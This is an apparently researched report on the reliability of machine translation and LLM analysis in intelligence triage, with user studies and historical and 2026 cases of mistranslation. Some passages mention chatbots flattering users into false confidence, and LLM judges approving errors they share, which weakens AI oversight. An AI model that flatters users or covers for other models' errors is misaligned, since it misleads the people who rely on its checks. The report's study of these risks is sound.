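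Coded insults are otherwise harmless words that insiders understand as insults. In Basque, for example, the word for dove, *uso*, can be an insult, but a model trained mostly on English may associate doves with peace, according to a primer from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group (CDT, 2023). Even a correct translation loses the insult, because the English word "dove" does not carry it.

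Recent models still lack some of this local knowledge. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) put 31 questions in Saudi dialect to Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, about things people learn by living in Saudi Arabia. Reviewers counted 466 errors in the answers. The test didn't cover sentiment, but understanding a sarcastic post often depends on the same kind of knowledge.

### When native speakers disagree

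Arabic had the lowest agreement in the polarization table and one of the highest machine scores. This is possible because the organizers scored systems against one final label per post, even where annotators had disagreed. The score of 0.849 measures how well a system reproduced those labels, not whether any particular Arabic speaker would accept them. Naseem and colleagues note that sarcasm and implied meanings made annotators draw on their own political knowledge. The agreement figures are also rough, since two formulas gave 0.29 and 0.70 for Urdu.

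Agreement also depends on how researchers collect the posts. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages, reports agreement from 0.46 to 0.81. Agreement was highest in Kinyarwanda and Twi, possibly because people had picked out only abusive-looking posts for those two languages. A random day's posts contain more borderline cases.

According to *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), when four annotators split evenly on posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali, Tigrinya or Yoruba, the final label gave priority to "hate". That may be sensible for a platform that wants to catch abuse, but a model trained on these labels will probably flag more posts than one trained with the opposite rule. In the Persian study, a native speaker who checked 150 of the sentiment labels accepted 136, so perhaps a tenth of the labels were doubtful, and some of the models' apparent errors may be errors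 in the labels.

### A fall in hostility that never happened

The number of posts a tool flags depends on its error rates as well as on what people write:

flagged = hostile posts × catch rate + other posts × false-alarm rate

Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are hostile, and a tool catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 80 + 90 = 170 posts. If the agency then installs a new translator that softens tone, and the catch rate falls to 60%, the tool flags 60 + 90 = 150. Measured hostility falls by about 12%, although people are posting as before.

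A larger sample makes this mistake more convincing. If the posts are a random sample, a fall from 170 to 150 in 1,000 could easily be chance, and a careful analyst might ignore it. A fall from 1,700 to 1,500 in 10,000 is too large to be chance, so a statistical test would confirm a real change, even though the change is in the software.

The new translator can also hide a rise. If hostile posts increased by 40%, from 100 to 140, it would flag 84 of those 140 and 86 of the other 860. The total would again be 170, so the chart would stay flat.

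An agency that knows its tool's error rates can estimate the true share of hostile posts:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the old translator, this gives (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%, which is correct. For the new one, the right calculation is (0.15 − 0.10) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10), also 10%. But if the agency keeps using the old catch rate of 80%, it gets about 7%. The false fall is then nearly 30%, compared with 12% without any correction, so correcting with the outdated rate is worse here than not correcting at all.

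An agency can test how a change in tools affects its results at little cost compared with the monitoring itself. Native speakers label a fixed set of posts from the agency's own sources, and staff rerun the whole process on them, from translation to sentiment label, whenever the translator, model or prompt changes. If the set includes 100 hostile posts, a drop in the share caught from 80% to 60% would probably reflect a real change, while a drop to 75% could be chance. Running the old and new tools side by side for a few weeks would also show how much the counts shift.

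With those precautions, the evidence supports using sentiment and stance labels to track large changes over time within one language and one set of sources, and to decide which posts a linguist reads first. Even a tool that stays the same needs occasional rechecking, because people invent new insults and a new crisis brings new subjects.

Comparing countries is much riskier. If two publics are equally hostile but the tool detects 80% of hostile posts in Persian and only 60% in Amharic, the Persian speakers will look more hostile, for the same reason that the tool showed a false fall. Adding more posts would not fix this.

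Labels are weakest as evidence of what one leader intends. A single speech gets one label, which may be wrong, since the LLMs mislabeled about a fifth of ordinary Persian posts. Even a correct label describes only the wording. A leader may threaten a neighbor to please voters at home and have no plans to attack, or may announce "routine exercises" in neutral language a week before an invasion.

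## What analysts can catch without knowing the language

The first person who could notice a mistranslation is usually an analyst doing triage who can't read the source text. This analyst can still check whether the English makes sense and whether it fits the rest of the conversation and what they already know about the subject. These checks are enough to catch a sentence about a beach hotel in the middle of a military report, but not an error that is plausible in context.

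### Believable errors

In *Machine Translation Believability*, Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021) call a translation believable if a reader who doesn't know the source language thinks it probably matches the original. One of their examples is a line from a talk about a fire that destroyed a collection of film negatives, in which the speaker says that a film called *Sputnik* survived because it was downtown. In one machine translation, *Sputnik* becomes "an interactive film", which is wrong but raises no suspicion. Another begins "spaghetti, the nigerian was in the middle of the city", which is unlikely to mislead anyone. A third, "sputnik was downtown, didn't look, never touched", has the main facts right, but a reader might well reject it. In triage, rejecting a correct translation can do as much harm as believing a wrong one, since either mistake can leave a relevant document marked NTR.

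The researchers had 63 professional translators rate neural machine translations of 1,976 TED talk passages from Arabic, Persian and Korean into English. The translators judged the English by itself before comparing it with the source text. Among the translations with below-average accuracy, 26% of the Arabic ones, 22% of the Korean and 19% of the Persian were above average for believability. Because these cut-offs are relative, the figures measure how often accuracy and believability diverge, not how often a reader would be fooled.

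Believability depended heavily on fluency (correlation 0.94). Today's systems write better English than the systems tested, so a larger share of their mistakes is probably believable. *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities* (Wang, 2025) makes the same argument about government services. It cites a UK survey of public service professionals in which 72% said their workplace training had never mentioned machine translation.

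Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Each visitor read four short Spanish messages with English translations, two of which were faulty, and picked which of two pictures showed the place in the message. In one message the writer had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation began "Write letters and signs", which pointed readers to the picture of a wall of sticky notes instead of the one of a decorated floor.

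Visitors with good Spanish noticed every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not changed meanings, and misleading translations lowered their accuracy just as they did for visitors with no Spanish. An agency therefore can't rely on someone with a year of evening classes to catch mistranslations. Visitors with no Spanish didn't even notice the clumsy English, although English speakers had spotted it in a pre-test. No type of error significantly affected confidence.

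Xiao and colleagues concluded that people relied on bad translations more because they didn't know what else to do than because they trusted them. After losing points to a misleading error, visitors more often tried to compare the Spanish with the English, but this did not help those who lacked good Spanish. Only 63 of the visitors knew no Spanish, and nothing was at stake, so professional analysts may well do better.

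Practice helps somewhat. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found that users got better at predicting where a translation system would be wrong, especially if they knew some of the source language. But they relied mainly on surface signs of error, which are few when the error is believable.

In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025), researchers reviewed 333 errors reported by evaluators and judged that 325 of them (98%), including 143 of the 149 major ones, were visible from the translation alone. This seems to contradict the points above, but the researchers already knew that each passage contained an error, which makes the signs much easier to see. The count also leaves out errors that nobody reported.

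### The study of US analysts

The most direct public evidence comes from Martindale and Carpuat, who tested 26 analysts from one US intelligence agency. All had at least three months' experience using machine translation for triage and knew little or no Persian. The analysts sorted 61 reader comments from Iranian news sites, some about the war in Ukraine and some about Hezbollah and ISIS.

The analysts marked each comment relevant or NTR. For each relevant comment, they also said which party it was about (Russia, Ukraine, Hezbollah or ISIS) and whether it was positive or negative about that party. The study calls this last judgment sentiment, though it is really stance. Two Persian linguists had labelled the 61 original comments to provide the right answers, and 32 were relevant.

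Twelve analysts saw one NMT translation of each comment, from NLLB-200. The other 14 also saw one from SYSTRAN, a commercial NMT system trained on different data and so unlikely to hallucinate the same content. All 26 also saw rule-based output from Motrans in half of their tasks.

With a single NMT translation, analysts identified the party correctly nearly 80% of the time and the stance 70.5% of the time; accuracy on relevance fell in between. Accuracy on stance was surprisingly similar whether the translation was too poor to convey the gist (67.7%) or better (72.5%). Analysts got more than a quarter of the stances wrong even with the better translations, so improving translation alone would probably not solve the problem.

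The study reports the effect of extra translations as odds ratios, the numbers by which the odds of a right judgment are multiplied. An analyst with odds of 3:1 makes three right judgments for every wrong one, or is right 75% of the time. Adding the second NMT translation had an odds ratio of 2.26 for relevance, which raises those odds to about 6.8:1, or 87% right. The table shows what the results imply for an analyst who starts at 3:1.

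| Translations shown | Odds of a correct relevance judgment | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| One NMT | 3:1 | 75% |
| One NMT and rule-based | 4.5:1 | 82% |
| Two NMT | 6.8:1 | 87% |
| Two NMT and rule-based | 5.3:1 | 84% |

The second NMT translation roughly halves this analyst's mistakes, from 25 in 100 to 13. With so few participants, the analyst's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between 80% and 92%, and the rule-based version might add almost nothing. All three translations together gave a smaller gain (to 84%) than the two NMT ones (to 87%), perhaps because the rough third version distracted analysts or made them doubt correct translations. The difference could also be chance.

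The rule-based Motrans version helped analysts identify the party, raising the odds of a correct answer from 3:1 to about 5.2:1, while the second NMT translation had no clear effect. Motrans is good with names, and six analysts mentioned using it to spot keywords. One took single words from it and put them "into the right spot of the neural translations". No combination significantly improved judgments of stance, so Martindale and Carpuat would not extend the use of MT beyond triage.

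When analysts were more confident, the odds that their judgment was right were about three times as high for relevance and nearly four times as high for stance. The second NMT translation made analysts more confident, but it doesn't seem to have made them overconfident, because their confidence still predicted whether they were right. This pattern would also appear, though, if analysts were sure of the easy comments, unsure of the hard ones and confidently wrong about a few with believable errors.

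Participants' sense of safety was a poorer guide. Of the participants, 73% felt they could safely get the right information from one NMT translation plus Motrans, and 65% felt the same about the two NMT translations, although the two NMT translations appeared to help more with relevance. Fewer than half felt safe with any single system.

The study has several limits:

- The systems predate LLMs, and the participants came from one agency and worked on one language.
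- The researchers chose the comments partly because translations misled. Each of the four tasks had at least two comments where NLLB-200 was misleading and SYSTRAN was not, and at least two where Motrans was the better one. This builds in some of the benefit of extra translations, which would help less often on ordinary traffic.
- The comments were short. Comparing two versions of a ten-page document takes much more effort, and Martindale and Carpuat warn that placing them in adjacent boxes may not be enough.
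- Accuracy counts a missed relevant comment and a false alarm equally, but an agency can recover from a false alarm much more easily.

The study does well on realism. Of the participants, 42% found the tasks about as hard as their usual work, 42% found them harder and 15% found them easier.

### Whether two systems make the same mistake

A second translation helps only if it is right where the first is wrong. Suppose two systems each get the key point of a message wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of messages and both are right in 81%, so when they agree, they are wrong about 1% of the time. If the systems share half their errors, both are wrong in 5% of messages and both are right in 85%, so they are wrong nearly 6% of the time when they agree, and the second system removes less than half of the original risk.

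There is little public evidence on whether LLMs make the same translation errors, and the best of it concerns an ancient language. Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026), in *From Outliers to Errors*, had four leading LLMs, among them GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, translate 1,700 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali. Software flagged the translations that differed most from three published human versions, and a panel of three other LLMs judged the flagged ones. Of the 150 passages with at least one major error, 132 had major errors in only one model's translation, 17 in two, one in three and none in all four.

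This is encouraging, but Grok, the weakest model, made about 116 of the 169 major errors, including many of those where only one model failed. The panel also never judged 322 of the 600 translations of those 150 passages, because the software hadn't flagged them. Even so, 20 pairs of errors fell on the same passage, counting the passage where three models failed as three pairs. If the errors had been independent across the 1,700 passages, there would have been about four such pairs.

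Studies of other tasks found much stronger overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more, even when built by different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

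In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. That matters to analysts who ask several chatbots for forecasts, but two bad translations are less likely to match, because a sentence can be mistranslated in many more ways than a multiple-choice question can be answered wrongly. The clearest danger is a gap that both models share. If a slang word was missing from their training text, for example, both may make the same plausible guess.

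An agency that replaces its NMT systems with two leading LLMs may therefore get better translations but a weaker cross-check. Pairing an LLM with an NMT system trained on separate data, or with rule-based output for names, would probably keep the outputs more independent. Asking one LLM for several versions is cheaper, but the differences would only show where the model is uncertain, not the errors it repeats in every version.

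Unlike most other aids, a second translation can also reveal an omission. If one version says that the colonel will not return "before 15 March" and the other leaves out the date, the analyst can see that something is missing. Omission or truncation was the most common type of major error in the Pali study, accounting for 52 of 169.

### Back-translation and question tables

Back-translation means translating the output back into its original language to compare it with the original. It suits a person who wrote the original and can't read the translation. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested it on 65 physicians who didn't know Chinese and had to decide whether to give patients a Chinese translation of English discharge instructions. One group saw a back-translation and the other saw a label from quality-estimation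 software.

Back-translation exposed dangerous errors better than the quality label did. For one faulty translation of instructions about antibiotics, 94% of the physicians who saw the back-translation rightly withheld it, compared with 53% of those who saw the label. Physicians made better decisions overall with the quality label, including decisions to use good translations.

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) compared four aids on 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish. Participants decided whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbor, first without help and then with one of the aids. Half of the 20 translations were safe, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. One aid, a question table, listed questions about the English text, each with one answer drawn from that text and another from the Spanish translated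 back into English.

| Aid | Final decisions that were right | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| LLM explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |

The aids that let people compare two texts themselves worked better than those that gave a verdict. With most of the aids, participants were also better at approving good translations than at stopping bad ones, whereas an agency worried about believable errors needs the reverse.

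An analyst is in the opposite position to these participants, able to read the output but not the original. A back-translation of an English output would be in Persian, which is no use to them, as Ki and colleagues acknowledge. Software could still compare the two Persian texts and report a mismatch, but back-translation can also hide errors. If a system confuses two villages in both directions, for example, the back-translation restores the right name. *AskQE* reports that GPT-4 could no longer identify about 10% to 14% of planted errors after back-translation.

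A question table adapts more easily. Ki and colleagues suggest that readers of incoming text could get questions based on a fresh translation of the source, with answers from both translations. For the truce story, a row might show the question "Who denied the agreement?" with the answers "the rebels" and "the ministry". The table would be a second translation with the differences picked out, which would help most with long documents. Ki and colleagues have not tested it on such readers.

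### Scores, highlights and LLM explanations

A single confidence score for a sentence doesn't tell the analyst which part to doubt. Martindale and Carpuat note that such scores often don't match the real chance of error unless developers train for it. The quality labels in the physicians' study were also poorly matched to actual errors. Of nine translations that could have caused moderate or worse harm, the software gave two its best rating and only two its worst.

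A translation model's confidence may become a less useful warning sign as models improve. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) compared warning signals on translations into English from Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka. Strong systems such as NLLB-200 were confident about most of the translations that a hallucination detector flagged. A low-confidence warning would have missed most of these translations, though they were not confirmed errors.

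Software can also highlight specific words that may be mistranslated. In the study by Ki and colleagues, highlights were the only aid that didn't significantly improve decisions, but they marked Spanish words that participants couldn't read. An analyst would see highlights on the English translation, so they might well be more useful. However, *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that LLMs agreed poorly with people about which words were wrong, and GPT-5.2 did best of those tested. Highlights on the English also can't mark an omission, because there is no word to highlight.

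Marking the source text as well would get around this. *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023) found that highlighting phrases that differ in meaning between a Portuguese text and its English translation helped bilingual reviewers find more errors, including errors of negation. Martindale and Carpuat note that someone who doesn't know the language could look up the highlighted source words in a dictionary. That is realistic for a place name but much less so for a verb ending that changes who did what.

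An LLM can check the translation and give the analyst reasons in plain English, but those reasons can persuade them of something false. In the table above, explanations from Llama 3 led participants to abandon a correct decision more often than any other aid did, yet participants rated them as helpful as the question table. Newer LLMs would probably explain better, but they may also be more convincing when wrong.

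A model used to check a machine translation will approve an error if it would have made the same one. Kim and colleagues found that LLM judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked wrong answers as right when they would have given the same answers. The effect was strongest for models from the same company. The checker should therefore come from a different developer than the translator. It should also see the source text and answer narrow questions. An analyst can safely send a document to a linguist when the checker flags an error, but the checker's approval is much weaker evidence.

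## Errors that reached decision-makers

Misreading a translation in a user study has no consequences for the participants, but an analyst's mistake can reach someone who deploys ships and aircraft. Few such mistakes become public. The most serious recent public case came from a chatbot's analysis of a ship's cargo, and nobody has reported that it involved a translation error.

### The Chinese ship

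In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the American military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military planned to intercept the ship, but just before the operation, officials checked the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on September 18, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

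The analyst behind the report worked at US Special Operations Command Pacific, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). According to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot's answer drew on both public information and classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications). The analyst then had AI rewrite that answer in the usual format of an intelligence report.

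CNN relied on four unnamed people, who did not all vouch for every part of the story. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes several paragraphs of CNN's text that show which sources supported which parts.

| Detail | Sources behind it |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | two of the four |
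| Military planes were in the air | one of those two, and one other |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | one |

The talk of war is therefore one person's opinion. CNN itself said, more mildly, that an operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked spiraling into a conflict. CNN could not learn what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot misread a harmless item or a suspicious one. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP.

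Some retellings changed the story. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report, when it was the analyst who made the mistake. The article also attributes the planes to "the two other sources", which makes it look as if separate pairs of witnesses described the boarding party and the planes, when one person was the source for both. Raw Story's full headline says the chatbot was "inventing" a smuggling threat, but according to CNN's text it misidentified material that was on the ship. LLM summaries make the same kinds of changes to speakers and claims, and these appeared within a day in ordinary news writing.

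### Where a check could have stopped it

The analyst had material about the manifest and could have made the easiest check at the start, which was to compare the chatbot's answer with the entry it was based on. None of the published accounts reports whether the chatbot pointed to a particular entry or whether the analyst looked at it.

Looking might not have been enough, because many parts used in nuclear work also have ordinary industrial uses. Someone who knows shipping documents may not know whether a particular pump or metal tube is suspicious, so the next check would have been to call a specialist in nuclear equipment.

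Human analysts have also gotten this kind of question wrong. In October 2002, a US intelligence estimate judged that aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enriching uranium. The Energy Department, which employed centrifuge experts, disagreed, and American inspectors later concluded that the tubes were most likely for rockets. The estimate recorded the department's dissent, so a careful reader could see that the identification was in dispute. Nothing published about the ship suggests that the report on it carried a similar warning.

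Mixing sources removed another check. If a person reads an intercepted call and a public shipping record and both point to the same cargo, the second source makes the first more credible. When a chatbot reads both and produces one answer, the reader can't tell whether the sources agreed or whether the chatbot found something in one and interpreted the other to fit. Asking what each source showed by itself would have distinguished these cases.

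A colleague could have asked that before the report went out, but it isn't public whether anyone else reviewed it. Once it was circulating, the people best placed to question it probably worked elsewhere, since the analyst belonged to a Pacific command and the ship was in the Middle East. They would have seen the finished text but not the exchange with the chatbot.

Officials caught the false report only at the last check, when they went back to the underlying intelligence just before an operation was due to start. They could do this because the material still existed and could be found in time. The high stakes probably prompted the search. If the report had only put the ship on a watch list, it might still be on file, uncorrected.

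One explanation for the missing early checks is that people check chatbots less than they should. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school finding that people using LLMs spend less and less time scrutinizing the results and rely on the AI's judgment even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". It also describes a Princeton paper finding that chatbots' flattery gives users false confidence and isolates them within their own biases. In the middle of a war with Iran, an analyst might well have half expected to find nuclear cargo. This account is plausible, but it remains a guess because nobody has published the analyst's prompts.

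### Why the format mattered

Schuler recounts that the report's familiar form apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. None of the original text is public, so the wording below is invented to show how this could happen.

| Form | Wording | What the reader infers |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answer | One item on the manifest could be a part used in uranium enrichment. | Somebody should check this. |
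| Standard report | The vessel is transporting components of a nuclear weapons program. | Somebody has checked this. |

For most of the history of intelligence work, readers could reasonably infer from a report's proper form that someone had done the research behind it. Writing in that form took training and time, and the people who could do it had usually done the research too. An LLM can produce the form in seconds from any input, so readers can no longer infer much from it about the work behind a report. Those who learned over many years to trust the form will go on trusting it for a while.

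The second use of AI may have only rearranged the first answer without adding false facts, in which case checking the report against its input would have found no errors. The harm came from removing the visible signs that the content was a chatbot's answer. Officials learned that AI had helped produce the report only when they dug into it, which suggests that it had no prominent label. A line at the top stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo and that nobody had confirmed the identification would have given commanders a reason to look into it days or hours earlier.

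The same thing could happen to a translation. An unverified machine translation pasted into a standard cable looks like a linguist's work, and the sentence identifying it as machine output is easy to lose when someone copies the text into the next document.

### Machine translations that people acted on

The best-known case of a machine translation leading to an arrest is from October 2017. A Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank posted a photograph on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic greeting meaning "good morning". Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement, questioned him for several hours and released him when they realized the mistake, for which Facebook apologized. The Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post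 before the arrest.

The false caption was believable because the photograph showed a bulldozer, and attackers in Israel had used bulldozers before. Context usually helps readers catch a mistranslation, but here it seemed to support the error. Israel's police force has many Arabic speakers, any of whom could have corrected it in seconds.

*Rest of World*, a technology news site, reported in 2023 on a Pashto-speaking Afghan woman whom a US court had refused asylum because her written application didn't match her interviews. She had told officials that she went through one event alone, but the application seemed to describe other people with her. A translator who worked on the case found that an automatic tool had changed "I" to "we". The error might count as minor on a typical scale, but to someone reading only the English, it looked as if she had changed her story, and they had no way to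 see that the translation was wrong.

Other errors have been so absurd that they were easy to recognize. During Xi Jinping's visit to Myanmar in January 2020, Facebook translated the Chinese president's name in Burmese posts as "Mr. Shithole". The company said its Burmese data didn't contain the name and the system had guessed. Reuters found that similar Burmese words beginning with "xi" and "shi" produced the same result. In July 2025, Meta's software mistranslated a Kannada post in which Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, paid respects to a dead actress. The English version reported that Siddaramaiah had died, then described the chief minister paying last respects. Meta apologized in both cases, and neither error seems to have had a diplomatic or political effect beyond embarrassment.

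In February 2025, NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, announced that it had ended an automatic subtitle service on its international news stream because the Chinese subtitles had called the Senkaku Islands by their Chinese name, Diaoyu. Japan controls the islands, but China claims them. Most Chinese readers would expect to see Diaoyu, but when a Japanese state-backed broadcaster used the name, it looked like conceding the claim. Software that picks the most common wording will keep making this mistake unless someone specifies which names to use in advance.

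Six months earlier, in August 2024, a contract employee had caused NHK more trouble over the same islands. While reading the news in Chinese on NHK's international radio, the employee departed from the script and said that the islands were Chinese territory. NHK apologized for that as well. Unlike the software's error, the employee's statement was presumably deliberate.

### Human interpreters and listeners

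On November 18, 1956, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Western diplomats at a reception in Moscow that history was on the Soviet side and added "*My vas pokhoronim*". The interpreter, Viktor Sukhodrev, translated this as "We will bury you". Envoys from twelve NATO countries and Israel left the room, and many Americans took the phrase as a threat of nuclear war.

Sukhodrev's translation, "We will bury you," was correct word for word, but Khrushchev was probably alluding to Marx's claim that capitalism produces its own gravediggers. In Russian, the phrase can also mean that the speaker will outlive someone and be there for the funeral. In 1963, Khrushchev explained that the West's own working class would do the burying. "We will outlast you" would have conveyed the idea better but lost the insult, which was also in the original. A current machine translation would very likely use the same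 words as Sukhodrev and score well on every translation metric, but the embassies needed a note explaining the allusion.

The Japanese word *mokusatsu* is the other standard example. Prime Minister Kantarō Suzuki used it on July 28, 1945, in response to the Allied demand for surrender. It can mean to withhold comment or to ignore with contempt, and the Allies took it as a rejection. Popular accounts blame this reading for the bombing of Hiroshima, but a gentler translation might have changed little. The order to use the atomic bomb dates from July 25, three days before Suzuki spoke, and the Japanese government had not accepted the terms.

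The Gulf of Tonkin case has much better evidence because Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, reconstructed it from the intercepts. The agency declassified his study in 2005. North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* on August 2, 1964, but the second attack reported on the night of August 4 never happened.

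Several errors led to the false report that North Vietnamese boats attacked the *Maddox* on 4 August 1964. Staff at an American listening post read an intercepted message as an order to prepare for an attack that night, and warned the ship. The NSA historian Robert Hanyok concluded that the boats were occupied with recovering craft damaged two days earlier. The *Maddox*'s crew, expecting an attack, interpreted confusing radar and sonar signals as boats and torpedoes. Within hours the commander on the scene cabled that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports, and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action.

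Officials in Washington knew of doubts that North Vietnam had attacked American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin on August 4, 1964, but an intercept helped persuade them, wrongly, that it had. In the NSA's English version, the North Vietnamese reported having "sacrificed two ships", which seemed to confirm the battle. An earlier translation from a listening post in the Philippines had "two comrades" instead, which fits the real fight on August 2. The NSA's version also appears to have combined separate messages. The NSA historian Robert Hanyok could not check the wording against the Vietnamese because the original text was missing from the files.

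President Johnson ordered air strikes before the evaluation was complete, and on August 7 Congress passed the resolution that he used to expand the war. Hanyok found that the NSA's later summaries of the incident left out nearly 90% of the relevant signals intelligence, most of which indicated that there had been no attack. Somebody reading only the summaries would have found a consistent story. People misread a message, mistranslated a noun, merged sources and summarized selectively, all without computer translation or summarization.

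The ship case ended differently from the 1964 case mainly because of how officials responded to doubt. In 1964, the commander at sea raised doubts, but the decision went ahead anyway. In 2026, by CNN's account, officials stopped the operation. The surviving material also mattered. Officials in 2026 could return to the intelligence about the ship, but the Vietnamese text from 1964 is missing, so even the agency's own historian could not settle what the message said.

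### What single cases can show

Cases like these are good evidence that a certain kind of failure can happen, and of how it happens. The 2017 arrest shows that police will act on an unchecked translation, which no benchmark could show. Cases can also show which check worked, and that an error can do damage without looking strange.

Press accounts are weaker on causes, particularly in the first days. After a US missile strike killed more than 150 people at an Iranian elementary school in 2026, critics were quick to blame AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that human error was responsible, citing people familiar with the campaign. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reported that investigators found a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that did not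 communicate with each other. The story of the ship has had no public investigation, so its details could change in the same way. For instance, the chatbot might turn out to have passed on an error already in the intelligence it read.

Single cases also can't give an error rate, because nobody outside knows how many AI-assisted reports were right, or how many wrong ones stayed secret. The number of public cases depends on three things:

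public cases = AI-assisted reports × share that are false × share of false ones that become public

Suppose American analysts produced 10,000 such reports in the spring of 2026. If one false report in ten becomes public, the one known case suggests about ten false reports, or 0.1%. If only one in a thousand does, it suggests about a thousand, or 10%. The case is equally consistent with both estimates. The 10,000 and both disclosure rates are hypothetical. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, CNN's Sean Lyngaas describes the Iran war as the conflict in which the US military has used AI most, but he gives no count of the reports involved. A Pentagon memo quoted in The Jerusalem Post sets a goal of giving leading AI models to three million civilian and military personnel, so the number of reports is probably growing quickly.

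The famous human errors have the same limitation. They are a handful chosen from decades of interpreting and eavesdropping because they were dramatic, so comparing them with the machine cases can't show whether people or machines are more reliable. Machine errors do differ in that the same software makes the same mistake for everyone. Facebook's gap in Burmese affected every post that contained the name, whereas Sukhodrev's choice of words affected one speech.

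To measure how often a tool makes serious errors, an organization needs access to all of its output. A government with one central translation tool, such as Canada's GCtranslate, which the federal Translation Bureau developed for public servants, can record how many texts pass through it. Complaints from a tool's first months would not show the error rate, because users report only the errors they notice. But if linguists checked 300 texts picked at random and found no serious error, the operator could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 texts contained one. An intelligence agency could run the same test on its chatbot-assisted reports, including those nobody has had reason to doubt.

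## Human review where errors have consequences

An operator can estimate how often a tool fails by checking a random sample, but when a commander is about to act on a message, someone needs to check that particular message. Martindale and Carpuat describe a US practice in which a language-enabled analyst verifies machine translation before anyone uses it in reporting.

The practice is sensible partly because nobody has to guess which translations are risky. But it was designed for translations, and an LLM summary or a chart of hostile posts can enter a report without anyone thinking of it as machine translation. It also doesn't specify how to verify a translation. A linguist might compare every sentence with the source text or skim both for the general sense, and readers couldn't tell from the report which was done.

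### What the written rules require

Intelligence Community Directive 203 tells analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources and to separate information from their own assumptions. An unchecked translation affects how far a reader should trust a source, so an analyst applying the directive carefully would mention it. However, the 2015 version predates LLMs, and analysts have to make that inference themselves. Air University notes that an LLM can give different outputs for identical inputs, which makes its work harder to trace than a person's.

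Directive 206 requires finished reports to cite the sources of significant information and describe what affects their reliability, such as a source's access or possible bias. Citing only an English machine translation would arguably satisfy it. But if the translation is wrong, a reader who checks the citation will find the same error, so it is safer to cite the original document as well.

The most detailed rules for correcting machine output come from outside government. ISO 18587, an international standard published in 2017, covers full post-editing, which means correcting the text until it is comparable to a human translation. The post-editor must make sure that nothing is missing or added. Post-editors need a degree in translation or languages, a degree in another field plus two years' full-time experience, or five years' experience. ISO 17100, the standard for human translation, requires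 a second linguist to compare the result with the source text, which ISO 18587 does not.

Ministries and alliances mostly have general principles or rules for their own translation services.

| Organization | Rule or practice | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | Officers draft, clear and approve each cable. | An officer can clear the English without reading the source text. |
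| Pentagon | Principles from 2020 call for human judgment and traceable AI. | Who checks an AI-written claim, and against what |
| NATO | Translators verify machine drafts of official texts. | Text that staff translate for themselves |
| European Union | Translators revise machine drafts using shared terminology. | How much checking routine texts get |
| United Nations | Translators draft official documents, and senior colleagues revise many of them. | Informal translation by other staff |

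The European Union's practice also varies by type of text. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay reports that the EU relies on people to post-edit AI translations but is expanding AI translation of press releases without human supervision. The EU's AI Act requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act exempts military, defense and national security uses, which include most of the cases where a mistranslation could be fatal.

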